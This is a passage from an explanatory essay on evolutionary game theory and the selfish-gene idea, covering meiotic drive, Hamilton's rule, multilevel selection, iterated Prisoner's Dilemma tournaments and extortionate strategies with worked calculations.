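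The experimenters grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, and moved a sample to fresh food every day. On plates where they preserved the spatial pattern of the colonies, all three strains survived, with patches of one strain advancing into patches of another. In shaken flasks, and on plates where they scrambled the pattern at each transfer, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels, though it neither attacked the others nor grew fastest. Their computer model suggests that when every cell can reach every other, the producers wipe out the sensitive strain and then lose to the resistant strain, because they have removed the only competitor that kept it in check. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, likewise found that movement can either support or endanger the coexistence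 of three such competitors.

UC Santa Cruz reported that Sinervo had found a second lizard species with the same three-way game, but Corl and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

### What the models assume

The calculations for Hawk–Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma assume a very large population in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. In a small population, chance can eliminate a strategy that selection would have kept, as it did in the lizard simulations. Location can matter as much as population size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which individuals on a grid play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only with their neighbours. With a high reward for exploiting a cooperator, defectors take over within a few generations, as the replicator equation predicts. With a lower reward, cooperators and defectors coexist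 indefinitely, although defecting still yields a higher payoff in every meeting.

The models also assume that individuals inherit a fixed strategy and carry it out correctly. Blue and yellow lizards apparently do not inherit theirs. *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2021) showed that random errors in behaviour can break an unstable cycle and leave a single strategy. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that does worse than some rival against every opponent eventually disappears, provided all strategies are present at the start. Even this most basic prediction may fail when people choose strategies by something other than simple imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two more sophisticated learning rules do not guarantee it.

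Finally, the game's payoffs and list of strategies are fixed, whereas both can change in nature. Friedman and colleagues found that the lizards' payoffs shift with temperature and population density. New strategies can also arise, and a strategy that was stable against the old alternatives may not be stable against a new one. Uller (2026) reports in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* that a new white-throated form of European wall lizard disrupted a balance among three colours that had lasted about a million years.

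These complications make it harder to predict how much aggression a population will show, but they don't show that replication alone produces it. The copying rule was the same in every version of Hawk–Dove, yet the stable share of Hawks was 10%, 50% or 100% depending on the value of the prize and the harm from injury, and a simple convention about ownership ended the fighting. The pessimistic argument's third premise, that selection produces competitive dispositions, therefore needs evidence about payoffs as well as replication: what a contest is worth, how much harm fighting does, who meets whom and what else an individual could do.

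## What "selfish" means in "the selfish gene"

Biologists call genes "selfish" in a technical sense that implies neither selfish behaviour in an animal nor selfish motives in a person. The phrase "the selfish gene" therefore doesn't make such evidence unnecessary, though it can seem to. If selection makes genes selfish, and genes build animals, it seems to follow that animals will be selfish too, along with anything else that selection shapes. Dawkins (1976) came close to saying this in the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, where he wrote that "anything that has evolved by natural selection should be selfish". Yet much of the book explains why animals help one another, which is consistent with genes being selfish only because the word has this technical sense.

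### The gene's-eye view

The American biologist George Williams laid the groundwork for the idea of the selfish gene in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He defined a gene as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several or many times the rate at which it changes by itself (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dawkins defined it as a stretch of chromosome that can last enough generations for selection to act on it. Neither definition specifies a length, but sexual reproduction reshuffles chromosomes in every generation, so a long stretch usually breaks up sooner than a short one.

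A gene's direct rivals are its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, because one allele can take up a larger share of those places only if the others take up less. Genes elsewhere in the same body are not rivals in this way. They are part of the gene's environment, like the climate or the food supply. A gene is selfish in this sense if its effects spread copies of itself, including copies in other bodies, whatever its carrier's motives or welfare. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins made the claim about replicators in general, arguing that adaptations are always for the good of replicators and not for the good of the vehicles that display them.

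The relevant effects of a gene are differences between its carriers and the carriers of an alternative allele. Haig writes in *The strategic gene* that biologists who take this view define basic terms in non-standard ways, and that for them a gene is a determinant of difference. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, uses reading as an example. No gene could produce the ability to read unaided, but if one allele caused a brain lesion that prevented its carriers from learning to read, its normal alternative would count as a gene "for" reading. In the same sense, a gene for feeding one's young is an allele whose carriers feed their young more than carriers of the alternative do.

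In the preface to the 1989 edition of his book, Dawkins called the gene's-eye view "a different way of seeing, not a different theory". Biologists who prefer to speak of individuals measure an individual's fitness by how many copies of its genes are in later generations, so the two descriptions should agree.

### How a selfish gene can make an unselfish mother

Dawkins defines selfish behaviour by its effects, not by thoughts or feelings. An individual behaves altruistically if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfishly if it does the opposite. He would call an oak tree altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less.

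Suppose a bird that neglects her chicks raises two in one year and two in the next. A bird that feeds them well raises six and dies of the effort. If a gene is rare, a mother will usually have one copy and pass it to half her young. A gene for feeding then reaches three surviving chicks, and its alternative reaches two. The gene for feeding spreads, although it shortens the lives of the mothers that have it. (Hamilton's rule states the general condition for helping relatives.)

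| Kind of selfishness | What it consists of | Does the mother that feeds her young show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-level | A gene's effects spread its own copies | Yes, the gene for feeding does |
| Behavioural | An individual improves its own survival chances at another's expense | No, she does the opposite |
| Motivational | A person or animal aims at its own advantage | Her behaviour and genes do not settle this |

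By Dawkins's definition, an animal can also behave selfishly without a selfish motive. The British philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling* (1979), describes a robin that drives intruders off its territory. The intruders may starve, but the robin does not weigh their claims or predict their fate. It "just wants the place clear". This behaviour fits Dawkins's definition, but Midgley thinks the word "selfish" is out of place for an animal that cannot conceive of taking more than its share.

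Dawkins did not always keep these senses apart. In the first chapter of his book, he wrote that gene selfishness "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour", with altruism as a limited exception, and urged readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish". In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, he called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence.

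### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Some genes spread even though they reduce the number of offspring their carriers raise, unlike a gene for parental care, which produces more surviving young. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such elements as stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this does nothing for the organism or harms it. The term is much narrower than Dawkins's "selfish gene", which covers any gene that selection has spread, including one for feeding chicks.

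Transposable elements are the most widespread kind of selfish genetic element. They insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, so a parent that inherited one copy may pass on several. In separate papers in *Nature* in 1980, Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, and Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued that this ability is enough to explain why much of the DNA in a genome is there. Sapienza later said he still thought the argument was correct. Transposable elements make up the largest single part of many genomes, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Most are parasitic, but some have acquired essential functions in their hosts.

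The harm can be severe when an element is new to a population. The P-element, a transposable element, spread through the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century. Geneticists discovered it by crossing recently caught flies with laboratory stocks descended from flies caught before it spread. As *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* describes, when the father had P-elements and the mother did not, the offspring could have undersized gonads, broken and rearranged chromosomes, high mutation rates and sterility.

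Meiotic drive works differently. An animal with two different alleles normally passes each to half its offspring, but a driving allele reaches more than half. Suppose that an allele kills every embryo that inherits it from both parents, and that a parent with one copy passes it to a share k of its offspring, whether the parent is male or female. Let p be the allele's share of the sperm and eggs that produce a generation. Then a share p² of the zygotes, or fertilised eggs, have two copies and die. A share 2p(1 − p) have one copy and survive, and they alone can pass the allele on. Its share of the next generation's sperm and eggs is therefore

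p′ = 2p(1 − p)k / (1 − p²) = 2kp / (1 + p)

This share stops changing when 1 + p = 2k, which gives a resting frequency of

p = 2k − 1

| Share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the allele (k) | Resting frequency (p) | Zygotes that die (p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |

With fair transmission, selection removes the allele. If k is 90%, it rises from 1% to 15% in five generations and to 66% in ten. It settles at 80%, where it kills 64% of zygotes and eight in nine survivors have one copy. Selection has favoured the allele at every step, while the share of zygotes that survive has fallen from nearly all to 36%.

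The best-known real case is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a group of linked genes that occupies about a third of chromosome 17. Inversions, in which a segment of chromosome has turned around, keep the group together, so the whole complex can count as one gene under Dawkins's definition. Half of a male carrier's sperm have the t-haplotype. The complex produces substances that impair the swimming of all his sperm, and an antidote that stays in the sperm that have the complex. As a result, 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit it. Most versions are lethal to mice that inherit two copies, and others cause sterility. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that matings between two carriers produced litters of about four pups instead of seven.

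The formula p = 2k − 1 does not apply to the t-haplotype, because female carriers pass it to only half their offspring. If we treat sperm and eggs separately, the equilibrium share of carriers among surviving animals is 1 − √((1 − k)/k) for a lethal allele that drives only in males. For k = 90%, two-thirds of the survivors are carriers and 20% of zygotes die. Presgraves and colleagues report that only between 0% and about 30% of mice in a population carry the t-haplotype, so something besides its lethality must limit its spread. One possible reason is that females often mate with several males, and a carrier's impaired sperm must then compete with a rival's.

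### The parliament of genes

Other genes in the body gain nothing from a driving gene's advantage and are harmed when it kills offspring. In 1971 the American biologist Egbert Leigh argued that selection on these other genes would usually suppress the driving gene. He compared the genome to a parliament in which a small "cabal" gains from the distortion and a much larger "commonwealth" loses. Because the commonwealth has far more genes, a mutation that stops the distortion is more likely to arise there.

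A gene that suppresses the lethal allele described above can gain a large advantage. At the allele's resting frequency, 80% of the sperm or eggs from a carrier's partners also have it. A carrier that passes the allele to 90% of its offspring therefore loses 72% of them. If a suppressor on another chromosome restores fair transmission, the carrier loses only 40%. The share of its offspring that survive rises from 28% to 60%, and half of the survivors inherit the suppressor.

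A suppressor can arise from a copy of the gene it suppresses. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. An altered copy of *Dox* on another chromosome produces small RNA molecules that silence it, so biologists rarely see the skewed sex ratio in nature. Presgraves and colleagues note that this makes known drivers such as *Dox* an unrepresentative sample, because a suppressed driver has no visible effect until researchers cross its carriers with flies that lack the suppressor.

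Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned Leigh's argument into a set of models. They considered distorters, genes that increase their own transmission by altering a trait of their carrier, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. If a distorter reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 10%, it spreads when more than about 56% of the remaining offspring inherit it. A gene that suppresses the distorter spreads if suppression harms the carrier less than the distortion does. A weak distorter may therefore persist, but a strong one will usually be suppressed. Selection also favours stronger distorters over weaker ones until the harm to the carrier outweighs the gain in transmission, which tends to make distorters strong enough for suppressors to spread.

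Scott and West then allowed new distorters and suppressors to arise repeatedly. The average distortion depended mainly on what fraction of genes gained from it. They estimate that about 4% of the genes in human females would gain from a surplus of daughters. If every gene is equally likely to produce a distorter or a suppressor, the long-run average distortion is 4/96, or about 4%, of what an unsuppressed gene would cause. Genome size and mutation rate made little difference while the group of genes that gained was small.

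This helps explain why biologists can usually predict an animal's traits by asking what would maximise its own fitness, even though selfish genetic elements are common. But the models do not cover drivers that gain by disabling rival sperm, such as the t-haplotype. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* gives the t-haplotype's age as 1.5 to 2 million years, yet extensive surveys have found no clear suppressor. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers readily give rise to suppressors and others do not. Leigh's argument shows that selection favours suppression, but suppression also requires a suitable mutation.

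### Midgley and Dawkins

Midgley's *Gene-juggling* replied to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who had used *The Selfish Gene* in a discussion of morality. It begins by saying that genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, "any more than atoms can be jealous". Midgley accused Dawkins of believing that human beings are exclusively self-interested, and of attributing motives to genes to support that belief. She wrote that calling genes selfish might be a metaphor, but that nobody could defend the part of it that implied conscious motive, and that only this part could lead from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish".

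She also objected, from genetics, that genes act together in complex ways, so a single gene does not govern a whole behaviour. She argued too that Dawkins defined "gene" so loosely that the word could describe any section of DNA, which in her view made his claim about the unit of selection empty.

Dawkins replied in 1981 that she had missed a definition on the fourth page of his book. Biologists use "selfish" for effects on survival, he said, just as physicists use "charm" for a property of particles. He disapproved of egoism and doubted that human emotions were fundamentally selfish. On the genetics, he answered that selection needs only a difference between genes that causes a difference between bodies. He compared the genome to a recipe, in which no word corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake but changing one word can change the whole cake. He had deliberately defined "gene" loosely,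 to include any stretch of DNA that lasts long enough for selection to act on it.

Midgley and Dawkins agreed about parental care. Midgley cited it as the main form of altruism in animals and as ruinous for egoism. Dawkins called this undisputed and pointed out that his book devoted a lot of space to care of the young.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for her tone but kept her main objections. She argued that the comparison with physics failed because nobody could mistake a particle's charm for the ordinary kind, whereas most sentences about selfish genes make sense, and sound familiar, when readers take "selfish" in its ordinary meaning. Dawkins had also written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before he defined the word. She asked why biologists did not say "self-replicating" or "self-perpetuating" instead.

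Dawkins was right about what he had defined, and Midgley misread him when she claimed that he based his theory on the emotions of genes. But her complaint about the language has held up better, since the phrase "born selfish" implies the conclusion that his definition rules out. In her analogy, several people cross a desert separately, and some unknowingly use up water that would have saved others. We can infer that the survivors were strong enough for that desert, but not that they were ruthless.

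### Genes as agents

Godfrey-Smith made a broader case against this way of speaking in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He objected to "agential" thinking, which treats evolution as a contest between entities with agendas, goals and strategies. He accepted that it can help biologists find hypotheses, but considered it a trap in discussions of what evolution fundamentally is, because people find it hard to stop once they start. He called the result "Darwinian paranoia". In 2000 he had argued that there are facts about which entities leave more copies and which ones a trait helps to survive, but no further fact about which is the "ultimate beneficiary". He traced the moral overtones of Dawkins's writing to the hint of agency in this kind of talk.

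The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended agential thinking in a 2011 review of Godfrey-Smith's book. He called the label "paranoia" a brilliant stroke of propaganda, and said he had expected the book to give many cases in which such thinking had misled biologists but had found none. He also noted that Godfrey-Smith often used agential language himself. In *Agential Thinking*, Veit (2026) thinks Dennett exaggerated in saying that Godfrey-Smith had offered no argument, but agrees that such a severe verdict needs actual examples of biologists being misled.

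The philosopher Samir Okasha took a middle position in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He was much more favourable to treating an evolved organism as an agent than to treating natural selection itself as one, and he thought the former was justified when the organism's traits work together towards a single goal. A mouse therefore resembles a single agent to the extent that distorters like the t-haplotype are rare, weak or suppressed, and the parliament of genes contributes by suppressing them.

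The lethal allele shows how thinking of genes as agents can both help and mislead. Asking how a gene could "get itself" into more offspring might lead a biologist to look for sabotaged sperm. But an agent that wanted as many descendants as possible would not destroy the population it lived in. If the allele reached all of a carrier's offspring (k = 100%), its frequency would climb towards 100%, nearly every zygote would die, and both the population and the allele would die out. Selection in each generation depends only on how the allele does relative to its alternative, so the prospect of extinction does not affect the allele's spread.

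A replicator is therefore not necessarily a selfish agent. Some replicators have no effect on their own spread. Godfrey-Smith points out that a gene can be copied forever while its frequency changes only by chance. Others may spread by making their carriers generous, and a carrier that behaves selfishly may have no selfish motive.

If selection has made an allele common, we can still infer that its effects, averaged over the bodies and conditions in which it occurred, left more copies than those of its alternatives. To predict those effects, we need to know how the gene gets into the next generation. Genes that depend equally on their carrier's sperm or eggs mostly gain from whatever helps the carrier breed. A gene that can jump around the genome, disable rival sperm or pass only through mothers can gain from something that harms the carrier, so biologists should expect to find conflict among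 such genes.

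## When selection favours cooperation

Defectors take over when individuals meet at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, yet many organisms help one another. In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that raises another individual's fitness, and altruism is cooperation that lowers the actor's own. *Sociobiology meets oncology* measures these effects over a lifetime and distinguishes this altruism from the everyday kind, which is conscious, so bacteria can be altruists. A bird that dies from feeding her chicks is an altruist by Dawkins's definition but not by this one, because she leaves more surviving young than a neglectful bird does.

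Selection can favour help that requires a sacrifice, mainly when the benefits fall disproportionately on others that carry the same trait or when they return to the helper. Birch (2017) points out in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that direct returns cannot explain the spread of a trait that reduces its bearer's lifetime reproduction. Such a trait spreads either because its benefits reach other carriers or because of something like chance or meiotic drive. If the benefits return to the helper, it gains over its lifetime despite the initial sacrifice, so its behaviour is cooperation but not, strictly, altruism.

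### From assortment to Hamilton's rule

Imagine a population in which each individual has one partner. An altruist gives its partner b extra offspring and has c fewer itself. Let a be the probability that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, and n the probability that a non-altruist's partner is one. On average, an altruist gains ab and loses c, while a non-altruist gains nb. Altruists leave more offspring if

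(a − n) × b > c

The difference a − n measures assortment, the tendency of carriers of the same trait to interact more often than chance predicts. If partners meet at random, the difference is zero and altruism declines, however large the benefit. If we write r for the difference, the condition for altruism to spread becomes rb > c, which is the rule the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, now called Hamilton's rule.

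Helping relatives is one source of assortment. Let r now be the probability that two relatives inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor, and let p be the altruistic gene's share of the population. As *Beyond classical Hamilton's Rule. State distribution asymmetry and the dynamics of altruism* (2019) explains, an altruist's relative has the altruistic gene with probability r + (1 − r)p. The second term is included because a relative may also have the gene from another source. For a non-altruist's relative, the probability is (1 − r)p, so the difference is again r.

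The table compares helping full siblings with helping first cousins. In both cases, everyone would have 4 offspring without any help, and helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer and the recipient with 3 more. Altruists make up 10% of the population. For simplicity, each individual has one copy of the gene.

| | Full siblings (r = 1/2) | First cousins (r = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit times relatedness (rb) | 1.5 | 0.375 |
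| Chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist | 55% | 21.25% |
| Chance that a non-altruist's partner is an altruist | 5% | 8.75% |
| Altruist's fitness | 4.65 | 3.64 |
| Non-altruist's fitness | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 11.1% | 8.7% |

Average fitness is 4.2 in both populations, so the help is equally useful in each. Altruism spreads among the siblings and declines among the cousins only because of who receives the help.

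Kinship matters here because it creates a correlation, but other things can create one too. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) notes that when the rule is derived from the Price equation, it depends essentially on the assortment between altruistic behaviours rather than on genetic relatedness. Birch lists several causes besides kin recognition. Offspring may settle near their birthplace, individuals with the same trait may prefer the same habitat, and "greenbeard" genes may give their carriers both a visible marker and a tendency to help others who have it. Computer programs can also meet the condition. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues evolved players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some developed a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves that let them recognise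 their own kind and resist invaders.

### Disputes about the rule

According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), biologists agree that Hamilton's rule works when the effects of helping simply add up, but disagree about how to treat other cases. For example, suppose partners meet at random, helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3, and two helpers who meet gain an extra 2 each. A helper then gets 4 from meeting another helper and loses 1 to a non-helper, while a non-helper gets 3 from a helper and nothing from another non-helper. Helpers do better once they exceed half the population, although the simple rule predicts that they will always decline because r is zero.

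One response is to redefine b and c as the slopes of a straight line fitted to data on fitness. The rule then holds in every case. But Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that fitting the line requires already knowing the outcome of selection. Birch agrees that this version, like the Price equation, makes no predictions, but still finds it useful for classifying explanations. Van Veelen instead adds terms for curved or joint effects, and thinks one sign of a well-chosen rule is that its costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.

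A separate dispute concerns inclusive fitness, Hamilton's method of crediting offspring to the individual whose behaviour produced them. It counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on the reproduction of others. It leaves out any unusual help or harm the individual receives from its neighbours. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have argued that inclusive fitness cannot explain extreme altruism, and have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help received. Wild and West reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) that crediting helpers with both the help they give and the help they receive counts some offspring twice, and so overestimates the advantage of helping. Neither side denies that help for relatives can evolve.

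### Counting by groups

Altruists may also spread because groups that contain more of them grow faster. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that selfish individuals would usually spread within groups faster than altruistic groups could replace selfish ones. The idea returned in the 1970s and 1980s as multilevel selection, which divides evolutionary change into between-group and within-group parts (Martins and Nomura, 2026, *Beyond formal equivalence*).

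With the same costs and benefits as before, take two groups of 100 in which everyone shares equally in the help that altruists provide.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.04 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.96 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 432 of 560 (77.1%) | 72 of 440 (16.4%) | 504 of 1,000 (50.4%) |

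Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because most of them are in the group that grows faster. In the Price equation, selection between groups adds 3.6 percentage points to their share and selection within groups subtracts 3.2.

Hamilton's rule gives the same result. The average altruist lives in a group where 68% are altruists, and the average non-altruist in one where 32% are. Assortment is the difference, 0.36. Multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost of 1. If the groups began with 70 and 30 altruists, assortment would be only 0.16 and the altruists' overall share would fall to 47.4%. Even in the first case, the altruists' gains will not last unless new groups with different mixtures keep forming, because their share falls within every group in every generation.

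*The role of the ecological scaffold* reports an apparent consensus that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent. Martins and Nomura found more disagreement. Of 68 studies that discussed the question, 12 called the approaches equivalent without qualification, 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the two explain different things, 39 said that equivalence depends on the case, and 3 said the approaches were not equivalent.

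Part of the difficulty is that groups can differ in success without any group-level cause. If one herd happens to contain the faster runners, it will grow faster even if no animal affects another, and the Price equation will still show a difference between groups. The offspring counts are correct either way, but explaining why altruism spread also requires knowing what caused the difference. Birch adds a practical limitation, which is that the multilevel version of Price's equation applies only to populations divided into distinct groups, whereas Hamilton's rule does not need them.

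### Repeated meetings

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who helps can be helped in return because the same two players may meet again. In each round, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Another round follows with probability w. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

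The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so two tit-for-tat players get 3/(1 − w) each. To find out whether another strategy can do better against tit-for-tat, we need to check only three. Tit-for-tat's next move depends solely on its opponent's last one, so the best reply must be to cooperate always, to defect always, or to alternate between defecting and cooperating. A constant defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. An alternator gets 5 and 0 in turn. Tit-for-tat players do at least as well with each other as a constant defector does against them if

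3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2

and at least as well as an alternator if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which means w ≥ 2/3

Tit-for-tat resists invasion if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, which means an average of at least three rounds. At a chance of 60%, tit-for-tat players get an average payoff of 7.5 against each other. A constant defector would get only 6.5 against them, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating would get 7.8 and could invade.

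Even when the chance of another round is above two thirds, tit-for-tat is not an ESS. Like Mice among Retaliators, unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then exploit them. A single tit-for-tat player also cannot spread the strategy among defectors. If the chance of another round is 90%, it gets 9 from each defector it meets, while defectors get 10 from one another. But two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, so the strategy can spread with a little assortment, if slightly more than one in 21 of its meetings are with its own kind.

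### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments and invited people to submit programs to play this game. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. It never outscored an opponent in a match, since it never defects more often than its opponent does. But it had the highest average score, because it scored well by cooperating with so many of the other programs.

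Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving programs from the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. The field suited tit-for-tat because entrants knew the results of the first tournament, many wrote programs that cooperated well with strategies like it, and players cooperated on 75% of moves.

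Tit-for-tat did worse when 1% of moves were mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake occurs. Borufsen's program coped better with such errors. When Knight and colleagues ran an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, it also finished highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Programs trained automatically took most of the top places.

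Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found no single best one. Axelrod had advised players to reciprocate, not to defect first, not to envy their opponents' scores and not to be too clever. The new results support reciprocating, and also support not defecting first when there are no mistakes or games are long. However, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper recommend being a little envious and see no need to avoid cleverness. They also advise matching the general level of cooperation.

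### Why extortion fails to last

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can control the relation between the two players' scores. They called these strategies "zero-determinant", after a step in the mathematics. Some fix the opponent's average score whatever the opponent does. Others are extortionate. They guarantee the player a surplus that is a fixed multiple of the opponent's, where surplus means the average payoff above the 1 that each player would get from mutual defection.

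The table gives an extortionate strategy with a multiple of three. The extortioner chooses each move at random, with a probability that depends on the last round.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
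| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and each figure in it is 1/26 of the figure to its right. In a long game, the extortioner's switches from cooperation to defection must balance its switches back, so the changes average zero. The last column must therefore also average zero, which makes the extortioner's surplus three times the opponent's.

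The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. It then averages 1.91, a surplus of 0.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73, a surplus of 2.73. If the opponent always defects, both players get 1.

In an evolving population, a successful extortioner soon has to play against its own copies. Since an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, two of them end up defecting permanently and average 1 each. An unconditional cooperator among them would average 1.91, so extortion cannot be an ESS. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) makes this argument and shows that another zero-determinant strategy, which fixes its opponent's average score at 2, has the same weakness. Against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, this strategy averaged 2.45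 to Pavlov's 2. However, it averaged only 2 against its own copies, whereas Pavlov players averaged 3 together, and Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mixture.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that selection favours generous strategies over extortionate ones. A generous player bears more of the loss than its opponent when payoffs fall below those of mutual cooperation. Simulated populations of 100 players evolved from extortion to generosity when only zero-determinant strategies could appear. When any strategy based only on the previous round could appear, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

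Extortion has better prospects where extortioners do not have to play one another. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), its prospects improve significantly when the two players belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) paired people with computer players in a long laboratory experiment, and the extortionate program outscored the generous one. Adami and Hintze also found that a zero-determinant strategy could be stable if it recognised its own kind and cooperated with them, although they expected opponents to evolve countermeasures. An exploitative strategy can therefore be stable, but winning each match is not enough to make it so.

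### Reputation, choice of partner and punishment

People who never meet again can cooperate if others know how they have behaved. In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those with a good reputation. Suppose everyone helps anyone who is not a known defector, and each potential helper knows a defector's record with probability q. For every chance to give and to receive, a cooperator gains b − c and a defector gains (1 − q)b. Cooperation pays if

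qb > c

The condition for cooperation through reputation has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with knowledge of reputations in place of relatedness. If helping gives the recipient three times what the helper loses, helpers must recognise a defector more than a third of the time. They must also be able to tell a justified refusal to help a defector from ordinary defection, or people who punish defectors this way will lose their own good reputations.

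Selection can also favour cooperation when individuals choose their partners. *Runaway Competition* describes "biological markets", in which individuals compete for others' help by being helpful themselves. If helping raises by m the chance of attracting a partner who provides a benefit b, selection favours helping when mb > c. For this to work, individuals need several possible partners, some evidence of who is helpful, and an easy way to leave a bad partner.

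Punishment favours cooperation when defectors can expect to lose more from being punished than they would from cooperating. But punishers usually lose something too, so those who cooperate without punishing do better than those who do both. This advantage is small when defectors are rare. When they are not, selection favours punishing only if it brings the punisher some return, such as a better reputation, or if its benefits go mainly to other punishers. The condition for compliance doesn't include the benefit b, so punishment can sustain useless or harmful behaviour as easily as cooperation.

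### When a group becomes an individual

A few times in the history of life, former competitors have become parts of a larger individual. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) lists the main ones: genes joined into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into the complex cells of animals and plants, single cells formed multicellular bodies, and some animals formed colonies like those of ants. In each case, according to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), entities that once reproduced independently now reproduce only within a larger individual.

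In the two-group example, with 70 altruists in one group and 30 in the other, altruism declined overall because altruists had fewer offspring than the other members of their group. If every member of a group had the same number of offspring, the altruists' share would instead rise from 50% to 51.6%. Any difference between groups in the share of altruists would then favour altruism, provided that helping added more offspring to the group than it took from the helper.

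Daughter cells that stay together after division are nearly identical genetically. Their relatedness is therefore close to 1, and selection favours almost any sacrifice that helps the other cells more than it harms the cell making it. As the group grows, however, mutant cells may multiply in ways that harm it. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* explains that division of labour can limit this conflict. Germ cells produce the next generation and body cells do other work, so a body cell that multiplies selfishly usually leaves no descendants after the body dies.

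Unrelated partners, such as the microbes that formed complex cells, cannot rely on kinship. Rainey writes that their reproductive interests must align and that they need some form of joint heredity. When neither partner can reproduce without the other, a partner no longer gains by harming the other.

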